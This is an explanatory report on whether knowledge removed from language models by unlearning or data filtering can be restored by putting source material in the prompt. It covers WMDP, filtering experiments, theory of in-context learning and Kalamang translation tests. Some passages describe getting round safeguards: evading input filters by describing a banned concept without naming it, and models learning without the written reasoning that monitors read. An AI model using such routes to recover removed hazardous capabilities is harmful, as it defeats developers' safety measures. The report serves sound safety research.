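# Can a capability removed from a language model be restored by putting source material in its prompt?

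## How capabilities are removed, and how models learn from a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. It can use information stored in its weights or supplied in its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how an input becomes an output, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The prompt is the text that a user or another program supplies along with the question. A model whose training data never included a particular firm's holiday rules can still answer questions about them if someone pastes the rules into the prompt.

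Developers sometimes want a model to be ignorant of a subject. They can change a finished model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge or ability, which researchers call unlearning, or they can filter the material out of the training data. Both methods affect the model's weights but not what a user later puts in the prompt, so a textbook, a set of papers or a handful of worked examples might restore what the developer removed. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) named this route ununlearning in *UnUnlearning* and argued that it works even when the removal is perfect.

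### Unlearning and data filtering

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can locate one document's contribution inside a model's weights and cut it out. A developer can, however, edit the training data and train again. For example, a company that must drop one website from a model trained on a web crawl can delete that site's pages and train a new model from scratch, so that the deleted pages have no effect on the new weights. This is the simplest case of exact unlearning, which produces a model indistinguishable from one trained without the chosen data. Exact unlearning removes only the influence of the chosen documents, so the new model may still state the same facts if another website repeats them.

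Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, meaning the examples whose influence the model should lose. Everything else in D is the retain set. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data yield different models, and the definition therefore compares probability distributions. Unlearning is exact when the models it produces follow the same distribution as models trained on D without F. A looser definition allows a gap between the two distributions, up to a stated tolerance. One widely used form requires, for every set of outcomes S,

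Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a probability of 10% for the retrained model can have at most about 11% for the unlearned one.

Exact unlearning takes a lot of computation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, describes a way to avoid full retraining. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so deleting an item affects only the sub-model that saw it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says the overhead of this method is too high for large language models and calls exact unlearning at their scale computationally infeasible.

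Most work on language models therefore uses approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights of an existing model and takes far less computation. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich used this approach to try to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) reports that later analysis found residual traces. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all proofs that an adjusted model resembles a retrained one concern simpler kinds of machine learning and do not carry over directly to language models. In practice, approximate unlearning of a language model therefore comes without such a guarantee.

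The clearest example of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They listed technical terms from biology papers related to biological threats, and their stricter filter dropped every training document that contained two or more of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A less strict version sent flagged documents from the final training phase to a small text classifier, which restored the ones it judged harmless. If a filter catches everything it should, the result is the model that exact unlearning aims to produce. Real filters select documents by topic, and they miss some harmful documents and remove some harmless ones.

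In experiments, the forget set and retain set are usually much smaller than the formal definition suggests. The TOFU benchmark consists of questions and answers about fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget some of the authors while still answering questions about the others. The questions about the authors to be forgotten form the forget set. When the request is to forget a real person or thing, developers usually assemble a forget set of related texts, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025).

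Yoon and colleagues object to the loose use of "unlearning". They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified set of data, judged against a model retrained without that data, and would call most safety work suppression, editing or alignment. Their objection has merit, because a model that only withholds an answer can pass a test of whether it has forgotten it. Safety research still uses the broader sense, and so does this report.

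### Why developers want removal

Privacy was the first motive for removing what a model has learned. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and researchers have often read that right as covering models trained on the data, though this legal interpretation is still disputed. Copyright is another motive, since an author may object to a novel being used as training data. The third motive, and the one this report concerns, is to remove dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

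The usual safeguard against misuse is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users have found many prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that unlearning offers deeper protection because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks.

A prompt that supplies the missing knowledge can defeat the safety aim without defeating the privacy aim. If a user types in a stranger's address and the model repeats it, deleting that address from the training data has still served its purpose. But if a user supplies a technical text and the model then performs a task its developer meant to prevent, the safety aim has failed, whatever the weights contain. Shumailov and colleagues therefore leave privacy out of their argument. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues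 (2025) regard privacy as the most workable application of unlearning because privacy requests concern particular data, whereas a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it kept.

### What WMDP measures

Researchers cannot publish a test made of truly dangerous questions, so they need a substitute. Li and colleagues built WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and the team removed any that its experts flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while the version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

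In one successful removal on this test, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.3% afterwards, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the method had also removed introductory material that the researchers wanted to keep.

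There is some evidence that WMDP scores track the hazardous knowledge they are a proxy for. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That check covers only one subject and one unlearning method, and both sets of questions are multiple-choice. A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks knowledge a malicious user would need, but a high score does not show that it could combine its facts into a working plan. A model that memorised phrases from published papers can also score as well as one that understands the subject better.

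Another weakness of the format is that the options can give away the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left a stricter set of 868. They also scored 1,076 questions without showing the model the rival options.

### In-context learning and the size of a prompt

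In-context learning means doing a task better because of material in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The effect lasts only as long as the material stays in the prompt. The simplest form of in-context learning is the few-shot prompt, which shows a few solved examples before the question. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 question-and-answer pairs in this way to try to elicit biology knowledge from their models. Anyone who can prompt a model can use this method. Further training on the missing text can also restore knowledge, but it requires a copy of the weights or a service that adjusts them.

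Solved examples tend to convey the format of an answer or a simple pattern. Source material, such as a chapter, a paper or a whole course, can convey far more. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten models on material they were very unlikely to have seen in training, including the law of an invented country and a newly designed programming language. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Stronger models now exist, but these results show that a model can have a text in its prompt and still be unable to work from it.

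The context window limits how much a prompt can hold. Developers measure it in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer documentation for the company's flagship model of September 2026, the window is 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may take up 922,000. Assume a textbook of 600 pages with 500 words on a page, and four tokens for every three words:

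600 × 500 = 300,000 words
300,000 × 4/3 = 400,000 tokens

Two such books fit into one prompt. A very large book, with 1,200 pages of 600 words each, would come to 960,000 tokens and be slightly too long. These figures are rough because formulas and tables raise the count, but a current context window easily holds an ordinary textbook.

The prompt cannot hold everything that a developer removes. The biology forget set for WMDP contains 24,453 documents, and O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to train models on it for two full passes. One pass is therefore about 152 million tokens, roughly 165 times the input limit above. Anyone who wants to restore a subject through the prompt has to choose which part of the literature to supply.

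### Resurfacing, reading and learning from the prompt

Changing the prompt can raise a model's score in different ways. Suppose a developer has made the model unlearn Esperanto, a constructed language with a very regular grammar.

Resurfacing is recovery in which a hint brings out knowledge still stored in the weights. For example, a tester gives a model that has unlearned Esperanto a few translated words, *kato* for "cat" and *libro* for "book", and asks what *knabo* means. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, "boy". If the model fails without the examples and succeeds with them, the word was most likely still in the weights. A model that knows German might also guess the meaning from *Knabe*, so the tester gives the same prompt to a control model trained without any Esperanto. Only the unlearned model's lead over the control counts as resurfacing.

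A model is reading when it takes the answer from the supplied text. For example, the prompt includes a word list with the entry "*knabo*: boy", and the question is what *knabo* means. The tester can check the source of the answer by changing the entry to "*knabo*: lamp". If the model then answers "lamp", it is reading; if it answers "boy", the answer came from the weights.

Researchers in this field give a model the same questions with and without a text that contains the answer. These paired open-book and closed-book tests mostly measure reading comprehension. For one such test, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, specifying that each should be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it.

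Learning from the prompt demands more, because the model must acquire a skill from the material and apply it to new cases. For example, the tester supplies a chapter explaining that the prefix *mal-* reverses a word's meaning, and a list that includes *varma*, "warm". The tester then asks for the word for "cold". *Malvarma* is not in the chapter, so the model has to build it. To rule out resurfacing, the tester can replace *mal-* throughout with an invented prefix, so that a model relying on real Esperanto will get the answer wrong. Dou and colleagues similarly altered real definitions and specifications for some of their tasks.

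Reading is hard to separate cleanly from learning. *CLBench-V* (2026), a test with visual documents, has three levels: finding the relevant evidence in the material, applying new information, and learning new knowledge. A question that requires combining two sentences from a text falls somewhere between reading and learning. Resurfacing is easier to distinguish. It shows that the removal was incomplete, so a more thorough method might prevent it, whereas reading and learning from the prompt can occur even in a model that never saw the subject.

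### A measure of recovery

Experiments report their results on different scales. The following ratio is this reference's own, for the purpose of comparing them:

R = (unlearned model's score with the material − its score without) / (original model's score without the material − unlearned model's score without)

Invented numbers show how it works.

| | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
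| Original model | 60% | 90% |
| Unlearned model | 28% | 58% |

Unlearning lowered this model's score by 32 points, and adding the text raised it by 30, so R is 30/32, or about 0.94. R is 0 if the text makes no difference, and 1 if the unlearned model does as well with the text as the original did from memory. R may well exceed 1 when the passage simply states the answers. For example, if the unlearned model had scored 90% with the text, R would be 62/32, or about 1.94.

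An experiment also needs the original model's score with the text, although the formula does not use it. In the table, both models gain equally from the text and the original reaches 90%, so the unlearned model still trails by 32 points when given the same pages. Taken alone, the R of 0.94 would suggest that removal achieved almost nothing. If the original had stayed at 60% with the text, the gap would be 2 points, and the unlearning would have done very little to hinder anyone who had the text.

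Guessing alone scores about 25% on questions with four options. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 28% cannot be distinguished from guessing, because its standard error is about 4.5 points; on 1,000 questions the error falls to 1.4 points. Scores below chance can also inflate R. Suppose an unlearned model often fails to name any option and scores 10%. If a few solved examples only got it to answer with a letter again, its score would rise to 25%. With an original score of 60%, R would be 15/50, or 0.30, although no knowledge had been recovered. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by taking whichever of the four letters the model rated most likely as its answer. Their procedure does not prevent a model from using the longest-option shortcut. A model that learned only that shortcut from the examples would score 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, giving an R of 0.56 with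 the unlearned and original scores in the table.

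## The theoretical argument that removal cannot hold

Shumailov and colleagues argue that removing a concept from a model usually leaves behind everything needed to explain that concept again. Their paper contains informal definitions, a worked example and an argument, but no experiment. They define a model's knowledge as what is stored in its weights, what it can look up and what is in its prompt. By that definition, a developer who changes only the weights never controls all of the model's knowledge.

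### The tiger example

The argument divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest units of knowledge, and theorems, the concepts that a model builds from them. The example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Three theorems follow:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model so that it can never reason about tigers. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. If a user writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can answer questions about tigers again. The developer could prevent this by also removing a concept this description depends on, but the model needs each of those concepts for something else. It can't recognise zebras without "big" and "striped",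 or cats without "ear", "eye" and "tail".

Shumailov and colleagues then state the claim in general terms. Let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned model and X̂ the inputs about the removed subject. With a suitable prompt,

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂),

which means that the unlearned model responds to those inputs much as the original did.

The argument applies even to exact unlearning, because the prompt relies only on knowledge that the developer kept. The best result any unlearning method can achieve is a model that never trained on tigers, but that model can still learn what a tiger is from a definition in its prompt. Better unlearning algorithms and data filtering therefore cannot solve the problem.

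The formula doesn't specify what counts as a suitable prompt. A prompt that lists all the answers would satisfy it, but then the model would only be reading them from the prompt. The claim matters for safety when a user can write or find the prompt without already knowing the answers. The definition of a tiger meets this condition because it is one short sentence from which the model can work out facts that aren't stated, such as that a tiger has a tail. A technical subject might need a whole textbook, and Shumailov and colleagues do not estimate how long the prompt would need to be. They also concede that models cannot solve some tasks perfectly from a description alone.

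### The argument as a dilemma

Without the animals, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model is useful largely because it can do a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt.
2. This ability is general, so it extends to subjects that the training data did not cover.
3. A subject that the developer has removed is one of those subjects.
4. Therefore a useful model can work on a removed subject when the prompt supplies the material.

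If this is right, the developer has to choose between a model that learns poorly from its prompt, and so is less useful, and a removal that anyone with the source material can undo. Bogen and colleagues compare the hope of avoiding this choice to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody has found a simple way to build a personal computer that runs every program except the harmful ones, and the researchers expect the same to be true of language models.

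The claim about usefulness is only partly true, because a model can be useful without being able to learn everything a prompt might teach. The best model that Dou and colleagues tested on unfamiliar material was a widely used commercial product, yet it failed most of the tasks even with the material in its prompt. A removed subject might be too hard for such a model to learn from its prompt. This protection weakens as models improve, and the developer has no control over it, since users want models that learn better from their documents.

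A developer might instead try to weaken the model's ability to learn from its prompt only on the removed subject. Some unlearning methods already do this by accident. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that leading methods often stop a model from using a removed fact even when the prompt states the correct answer. The paper treats this as a defect, because users expect a model to use the documents they supply, and proposes variants of the methods that avoid it. But the effect could be useful to a developer who wants the model to be unable to work on the subject at all.

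This finding also weakens one step in the argument. Shumailov and colleagues reason that if ununlearning defeats exact unlearning, it must be a greater problem for imperfect methods. That is true of resurfacing, but not necessarily of reading or of learning from the prompt. After exact unlearning, the model can still treat a text on the removed subject like any other unfamiliar text, while an approximate method may train it to respond badly to anything on that subject. An approximately unlearned model can therefore know more about the subject than an exactly unlearned one and still be worse at using a text about it.

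### Whether a prompt teaches or reminds

The claim that learning from a prompt is general depends on how in-context learning works, which researchers disagree about. One view is that the examples in a prompt only help a model recognise a task it learned in training. If so, a prompt could not teach the model a task it never learned in training.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out this view mathematically. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, gives "Polish" as the most probable next word. The examples show that a nationality should come next, but the prompt does not contain Curie's nationality, so the model must get it from its weights.

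Their theory assumes that a hidden "concept" shapes each training document, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(concept | prompt) is proportional to the concept's probability before the prompt (its prior) times the probability of the prompt under that concept. Suppose two concepts have equal priors, and each example in the prompt is four times as probable under the right one. After one example the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the right concept, and after five they are 1,024 to 1. Xie and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, if the right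 concept is distinct enough from the others. Networks they trained on a small artificial dataset behaved in line with the theory.

The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those behind the training data, so the theory predicts that a few examples can bring back a suppressed capability but not one that is truly absent. Suppressing a concept can be pictured as giving it a very low prior. If the odds against the concept start at a million to one and each example multiplies the odds in its favour by four, ten examples make the odds about even, because 4^10 is 1,048,576. Fifteen examples make them about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. But if removal is complete and the prior is zero, it stays at zero after any number of examples, and the model falls back on the closest concept it still has.

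However, the prediction depends on how broad a concept is. Textbooks define terms and then use them, and a model may have learned this pattern from its training data. A prompt that defines a tiger fits the pattern, so the model could follow the prompt without having a concept of a tiger. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of explanations, also describes a Bayesian analysis in which transformers, the networks behind current language models, handled types of mathematical function that were absent from their training. A Bayesian account of in-context learning is therefore compatible with learning something new from a prompt.

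Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested whether models go beyond recognising a task. They used 16 sets of classification problems, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, and three families of models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. They varied the labels on the examples in the prompt:

- With correct labels, a model could both recognise the task and learn from the examples.
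- With random labels, it could recognise the task, but the pairing of texts with labels taught it nothing.
- With arbitrary labels, such as numbers in place of "positive" and "negative", and no instructions, it had to work out from the examples what each number stood for.

With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 percentage points after eight examples, but larger models and longer prompts did little better. With arbitrary labels, scores rose with both model size and the number of examples, though small models hardly improved however many examples they had. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. These results suggest that even small models can easily recognise a task, but that learning a new rule requires a larger model.

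The models in this experiment had already been trained on positive and negative reviews, so the new rule only required them to learn new labels, such as 1 for positive. In the tiger example, the prompt likewise attaches a new word to ideas the model already has. The experiment therefore supports the argument where the underlying concepts remain, but it doesn't show that a model can learn a subject whose concepts are also missing. Pan and colleagues caution that apparent learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches a pattern in the prompt to something from training. Scores with arbitrary labels also rose more slowly on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

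Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, used a task that was certainly absent from training. They gave models private messages between two of the authors and asked who had written each one. The models had to learn the two writing styles from labelled examples in the prompt. Llama 2 models did significantly better than guessing, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. This is stronger evidence of new learning than experiments that only change the labels, although the models probably already had a general idea of how writing styles differ.

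Kossen and colleagues also found that when the labels in a prompt contradicted what a model had learned in training, its performance improved with more examples and then levelled off. None of the extra instructions they tried fully corrected this. The models also relied more on examples near the end of the prompt. The first finding may matter for unlearning, since some methods train a model to give a substitute answer, which source material then has to overcome. A model that was never trained on the subject has no such substitute, although its other knowledge may still lead to a wrong answer.

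In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the two abilities during training and found that they compete within the same model. Stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. So a model's skill at learning new tasks depends on how its training went as well as its size.

The two views make different predictions for a removed capability:

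| State of the removed subject | If prompts only help a model recognise learned tasks | If models can also learn new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, but still in the weights | A few examples bring it back | A few examples bring it back |
| Absent, but related concepts remain | Examples fail, and the model uses the nearest task it knows | Source material can restore it, especially in larger models |
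| Absent, and underlying concepts are missing too | Examples fail | The prompt must teach the underlying concepts as well |

The evidence now suggests that models can learn new tasks from a prompt, at least simple ones. The message experiment is hard to explain as recognition alone, and Dou and colleagues also found that unfamiliar material in the prompt let models solve tasks that were almost impossible without it. But most classification tasks require a model to learn only one rule, whereas a technical subject has many rules that depend on each other. Learning a language from a grammar book is closer to learning a technical subject.

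### How much would have to go

A model that can generally learn from text may still be unable to learn from a particular text. Someone who reads well can't follow an advanced physics paper without knowing the mathematics behind it. A developer could therefore remove a subject's underlying concepts along with the subject, so that the model would have to learn both from the prompt.

The number of explanations needed in the prompt grows quickly with each level of concepts removed. Suppose every concept depends on five others, with no overlap, and explaining one takes 400 tokens. If the developer removes only the top concept, a single explanation restores it. Restoring two levels takes 1 + 5 = 6 explanations, three levels 31, and five levels 781. Those 781 come to about 312,000 tokens, which still fits into the largest current prompts. Six levels would need 3,906 explanations and about 1.56 million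 tokens, well over the input limit of GPT-6 Astra. Real concepts overlap, so the actual numbers would be lower.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of correctly learning each concept that a prompt explains, and a task requires all of them. If errors are independent, the chance of success is about 73% with 31 concepts (0.99^31) and about 21% with 156, the number for four levels. A deep removal could therefore hinder a user well before the material becomes too long to fit in the prompt.

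But the model would also lose every other use of those 3,906 concepts. The unlearning that Li and colleagues tested cut the score on introductory virology to about the level of guessing, which suggests that such losses can happen in practice. Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man as an example. If a developer deletes only copyrighted pictures of the character, photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might work, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes.

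The image generator CommonCanvas shows how a concept can survive a narrow removal. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, some of which showed the character. Bogen and colleagues show that the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse. The prompt doesn't have to explain the character, because enough of the concept remained in the training data.

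Barez and colleagues make a similar argument about dangerous capabilities. They distinguish capabilities from knowledge, which may be a single fact. A capability arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, each perhaps harmless on its own. For example, a model might rebuild a removed cybersecurity skill from the basic programming knowledge that every useful coding assistant needs. If so, a model could recover a capability without being given any source material.

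Barez and colleagues also point out that removing more knowledge can make a model less safe. A model without a detailed understanding of security weaknesses may miss them in the code it writes or checks. Their paper surveys open problems and does not measure how often models rebuild removed capabilities. That probably depends on the subject, because a model can sometimes work out a general method from first principles but cannot derive the result of a particular experiment or an arbitrary number.

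The formal definition of unlearning permits this kind of recovery. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that must unlearn mathematical reasoning examples its developer had no right to train it on. The model may keep its skill in mathematics only if a model retrained without those examples would have the same skill. So keeping a capability that the remaining data can produce on its own does not count as a failure of unlearning. It is still a failure when the goal is safety, because the developer wanted the capability gone whatever its source.

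### Removing information and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues explain why these two standards are easy to confuse. They use "removal" for what exact unlearning does and "suppression" for making certain outputs less likely, either by adjusting the model or by putting filters around it. A suppressed model may still hold the information, and a model retrained without it may still produce something very similar. For example, a model might generate a phone number that was never in its training data because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

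*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical account of suppression. It treats a model as a backbone, which turns the prompt into a series of internal numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into words. It then derives two limits on how much information about a removed fact can be found, one for the output and one for the internal numbers. A developer can make the amount in the output very small by adjusting the decoder alone. But the amount in the internal numbers stays above zero, because it depends only on the backbone. According to the paper, this is how existing unlearning methods can hide a fact without erasing it. The right prompt could bring such a fact back, whereas the tiger example works even when nothing about tigers remains in the model.

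The distinction also affects privacy. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of many similar people. A user then gives the model that person's address and other basic details, and the model correctly infers a health condition. Bogen and colleagues give this as an example of ununlearning. Although the retrained model never learned from the person's records, it still reveals private information that wasn't in the prompt either.

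On safety, Bogen and colleagues agree with Shumailov and colleagues that a user can bring removed information back through the prompt, and they add that the model's answer might even be the same as if nothing had been unlearned. They note that tests of unlearning often do not check for this. WMDP's multiple-choice questions, for instance, do not let a user supply material and have the model reason about it at length.

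Both groups conclude that developers also need to control a model's inputs and outputs. Shumailov and colleagues call for filters that continually check for attempts to reintroduce removed knowledge, but these filters have weaknesses. Whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can describe a forbidden concept without naming it, for example by writing "big, striped cat" instead of "tiger". A malicious user can also learn from a refusal which requests are worth pursuing. And a filter must recognise a subject to block it, so some part of the system must keep the knowledge that the developer removed from the model.

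### The reply from visible reasoning

A defender of removal can accept most of this and still argue that removal can help without making a capability impossible, by forcing the model to rebuild it where someone can see. A model that has memorised a dangerous fact can use it without any visible sign. If the fact is missing, the model has to take it from the prompt or work it out. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, known as a chain of thought, and a person or another program can read those steps and intervene.

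The argument is strongest when a model recombines harmless knowledge, because the request may contain nothing suspicious and the written reasoning may be the only sign of what the model is doing. A long derivation also gives a monitor more chances to detect the problem than a single recalled fact would. When a user supplies a textbook, the written reasoning matters less because the operator can check the prompt itself. Removal still helps in a limited way in that case, because the user has to reveal the material.

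But models can learn from a prompt without writing any reasoning. Kossen and colleagues took each prediction directly from the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible labels, and the models still learned to tell the two authors apart. This was a simple task, and a long technical problem may well require written steps. Even so, the experiment shows that a model missing a skill does not always have to write out its reasoning, and more capable models may be able to do more without written steps.

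In 2026 the reply therefore depends on several conditions. The task must be hard enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning, and the written steps must reflect how it reaches its answer. Someone who knows the subject well enough to recognise a dangerous step must also check them. A company that runs its own model can try to meet these conditions. It cannot do so for a model whose weights it has published, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer, where the company sees neither the prompt nor the reasoning.

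## Tests of learning a new skill from a book

An ideal removal would leave a model that behaves as if it had never seen the removed subject. Researchers can therefore use a model that really never saw a subject as a stand-in, and test whether a book in the prompt makes up for the missing knowledge. The model's weights hold nothing about the subject, so resurfacing cannot explain any improvement. These tests apply most directly to data filtering and exact unlearning. They do not show how a model behaves after approximate unlearning, which can leave traces of a subject behind or make the model worse at using texts about it.

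Suitable skills are hard to find, because most subjects with a good textbook also appear all over the web. Rare languages are an exception. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 1,904 languages with a detailed grammar of at least 300 pages, although most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have too little text to train a translation system.

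### Machine Translation from One Book

In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues published *Machine Translation from One Book*, a test in which a model translates between English and Kalamang. Kalamang has virtually no presence on the web, according to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same test. The model receives up to three kinds of material:

- a grammar book that describes the language's sounds, word forms and sentence structure
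- a list of Kalamang words with their parts of speech and English meanings
- 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations

Researchers score the results with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a correct one. Precision is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the correct version, and recall is the share of the correct version's sequences that the translation contains. The usual formula gives recall more weight:

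chrF = 100 × (5 × precision × recall) / (4 × precision + recall)

A chrF score measures how close a translation's spelling is to the correct answer, and only indirectly whether the translation is right. For example, a model might write the Esperanto word *varma* ("warm") when the correct answer is *malvarma* ("cold"). If we count only two-letter sequences for simplicity, all four in *varma* occur among the seven in *malvarma*, so precision is 1 and recall is 4/7. The score is 62.5, although the translation means the opposite of the correct answer.

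Shaw and colleagues report the main scores for translation from English into Kalamang. Tanzer and colleagues reached 45.8 with models that could not hold the whole book in their prompt. A linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. In 2024 Google's Gemini team put the entire book in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold a million tokens, and the model scored 59.1.

Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 59.0 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which scored 17.4 without any material, 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with the sentence pairs alone and 58.2 with both. These results are strong evidence that a prompt can give a model a skill it did not learn in training.

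These results are weaker evidence that a model learned Kalamang better than a person did. The standard deviation of the GPT-4.1 scores with material is about 3 points, which is more than the gap between Gemini and the linguist. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) also criticises the test. The test has only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the human learner may have picked up some of the language from them. In the Gemini team's evaluation, this learner, who was not fluent in Kalamang, rated both their own translations and the model's.

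The recovery ratio R does not apply here, because it requires an original model that learned Kalamang in training. The nearest substitute is the linguist, who also learned only from the supplied material. A model that matches the linguist has learned about as much from the book as a trained reader did, but may still be far from speaking the language. Researchers still use the test, sometimes with less text. *SIEVE* (2026), for example, supplies a version of the grammar cut to about 50,000 tokens.

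### Explanations and example sentences

The overall score does not show which part of the book helped, so Aycock and colleagues divided the 500-page book in two. One part held the example sentences with their translations, along with pairs of words and phrases, and the other held the grammar explanations. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family as Gemini 1.5 Pro, either part, both or neither. They scored 100 sentences in each direction with chrF++, a variant of chrF that takes word order into account, so their scores are not directly comparable with those above.

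| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with glosses, in a clean layout | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's examples, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
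| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but provide nearly all of the benefit. For translation into English, the examples alone scored slightly higher than the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but the difference shrank to 0.7 when the researchers set out the examples cleanly with glosses, which label each part of a Kalamang sentence with its meaning or grammatical role. Aycock and colleagues found no significant advantage from adding the explanations.

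When the model had no other material, the explanations raised its score for translation into Kalamang from 11.0 to 22.6. A plain word list did better with about a ninth of the text. Aycock and colleagues found that scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, while the prompt's length made no detectable difference. The explanations quote many Kalamang words, so they may have worked mainly as a poor dictionary. This analysis is correlational and does not rule out a small contribution from the rules themselves.

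The researchers also trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on a single graphics processor. NLLB scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book and well above Gemini's 26.6 with the same sentences in its prompt. Into English, NLLB scored 28.6, below Gemini's 33.1 with the same sentences. Reaching Gemini's score into Kalamang therefore does not require understanding the grammar, since ordinary training on sentence pairs gives almost the same result.

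Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini already knew to some extent. Without any material, the model scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani. Adding a whole grammar book lowered the score to 22.2, while adding only the book's examples left it almost unchanged at 25.8. Shaw and colleagues report that Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages. In all but three cases, the model translated better with just a dictionary and the book's sentence pairs than with the full book.

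Models can make some use of grammatical information when the task calls for it. Aycock and colleagues used a linguistic database to write a summary of Kalamang's features, such as its word order. They then asked Gemini to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones and to write glosses, which label the parts of each word. The summary combined with the book's examples gave the best results on both tasks, but beat the examples alone by at most 3 points. The book's explanations again did badly. In the gloss test, Gemini labelled 21.0% of word parts correctly with the explanations, 45.4% with the examples, and 46.1% with the examples and the summary.

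GPT-4.1, the newest model in these experiments, still gained only 1.5 points when Shaw and colleagues added the Kalamang grammar to the sentence pairs. Later models that reason at length before answering may get more from an explanation.

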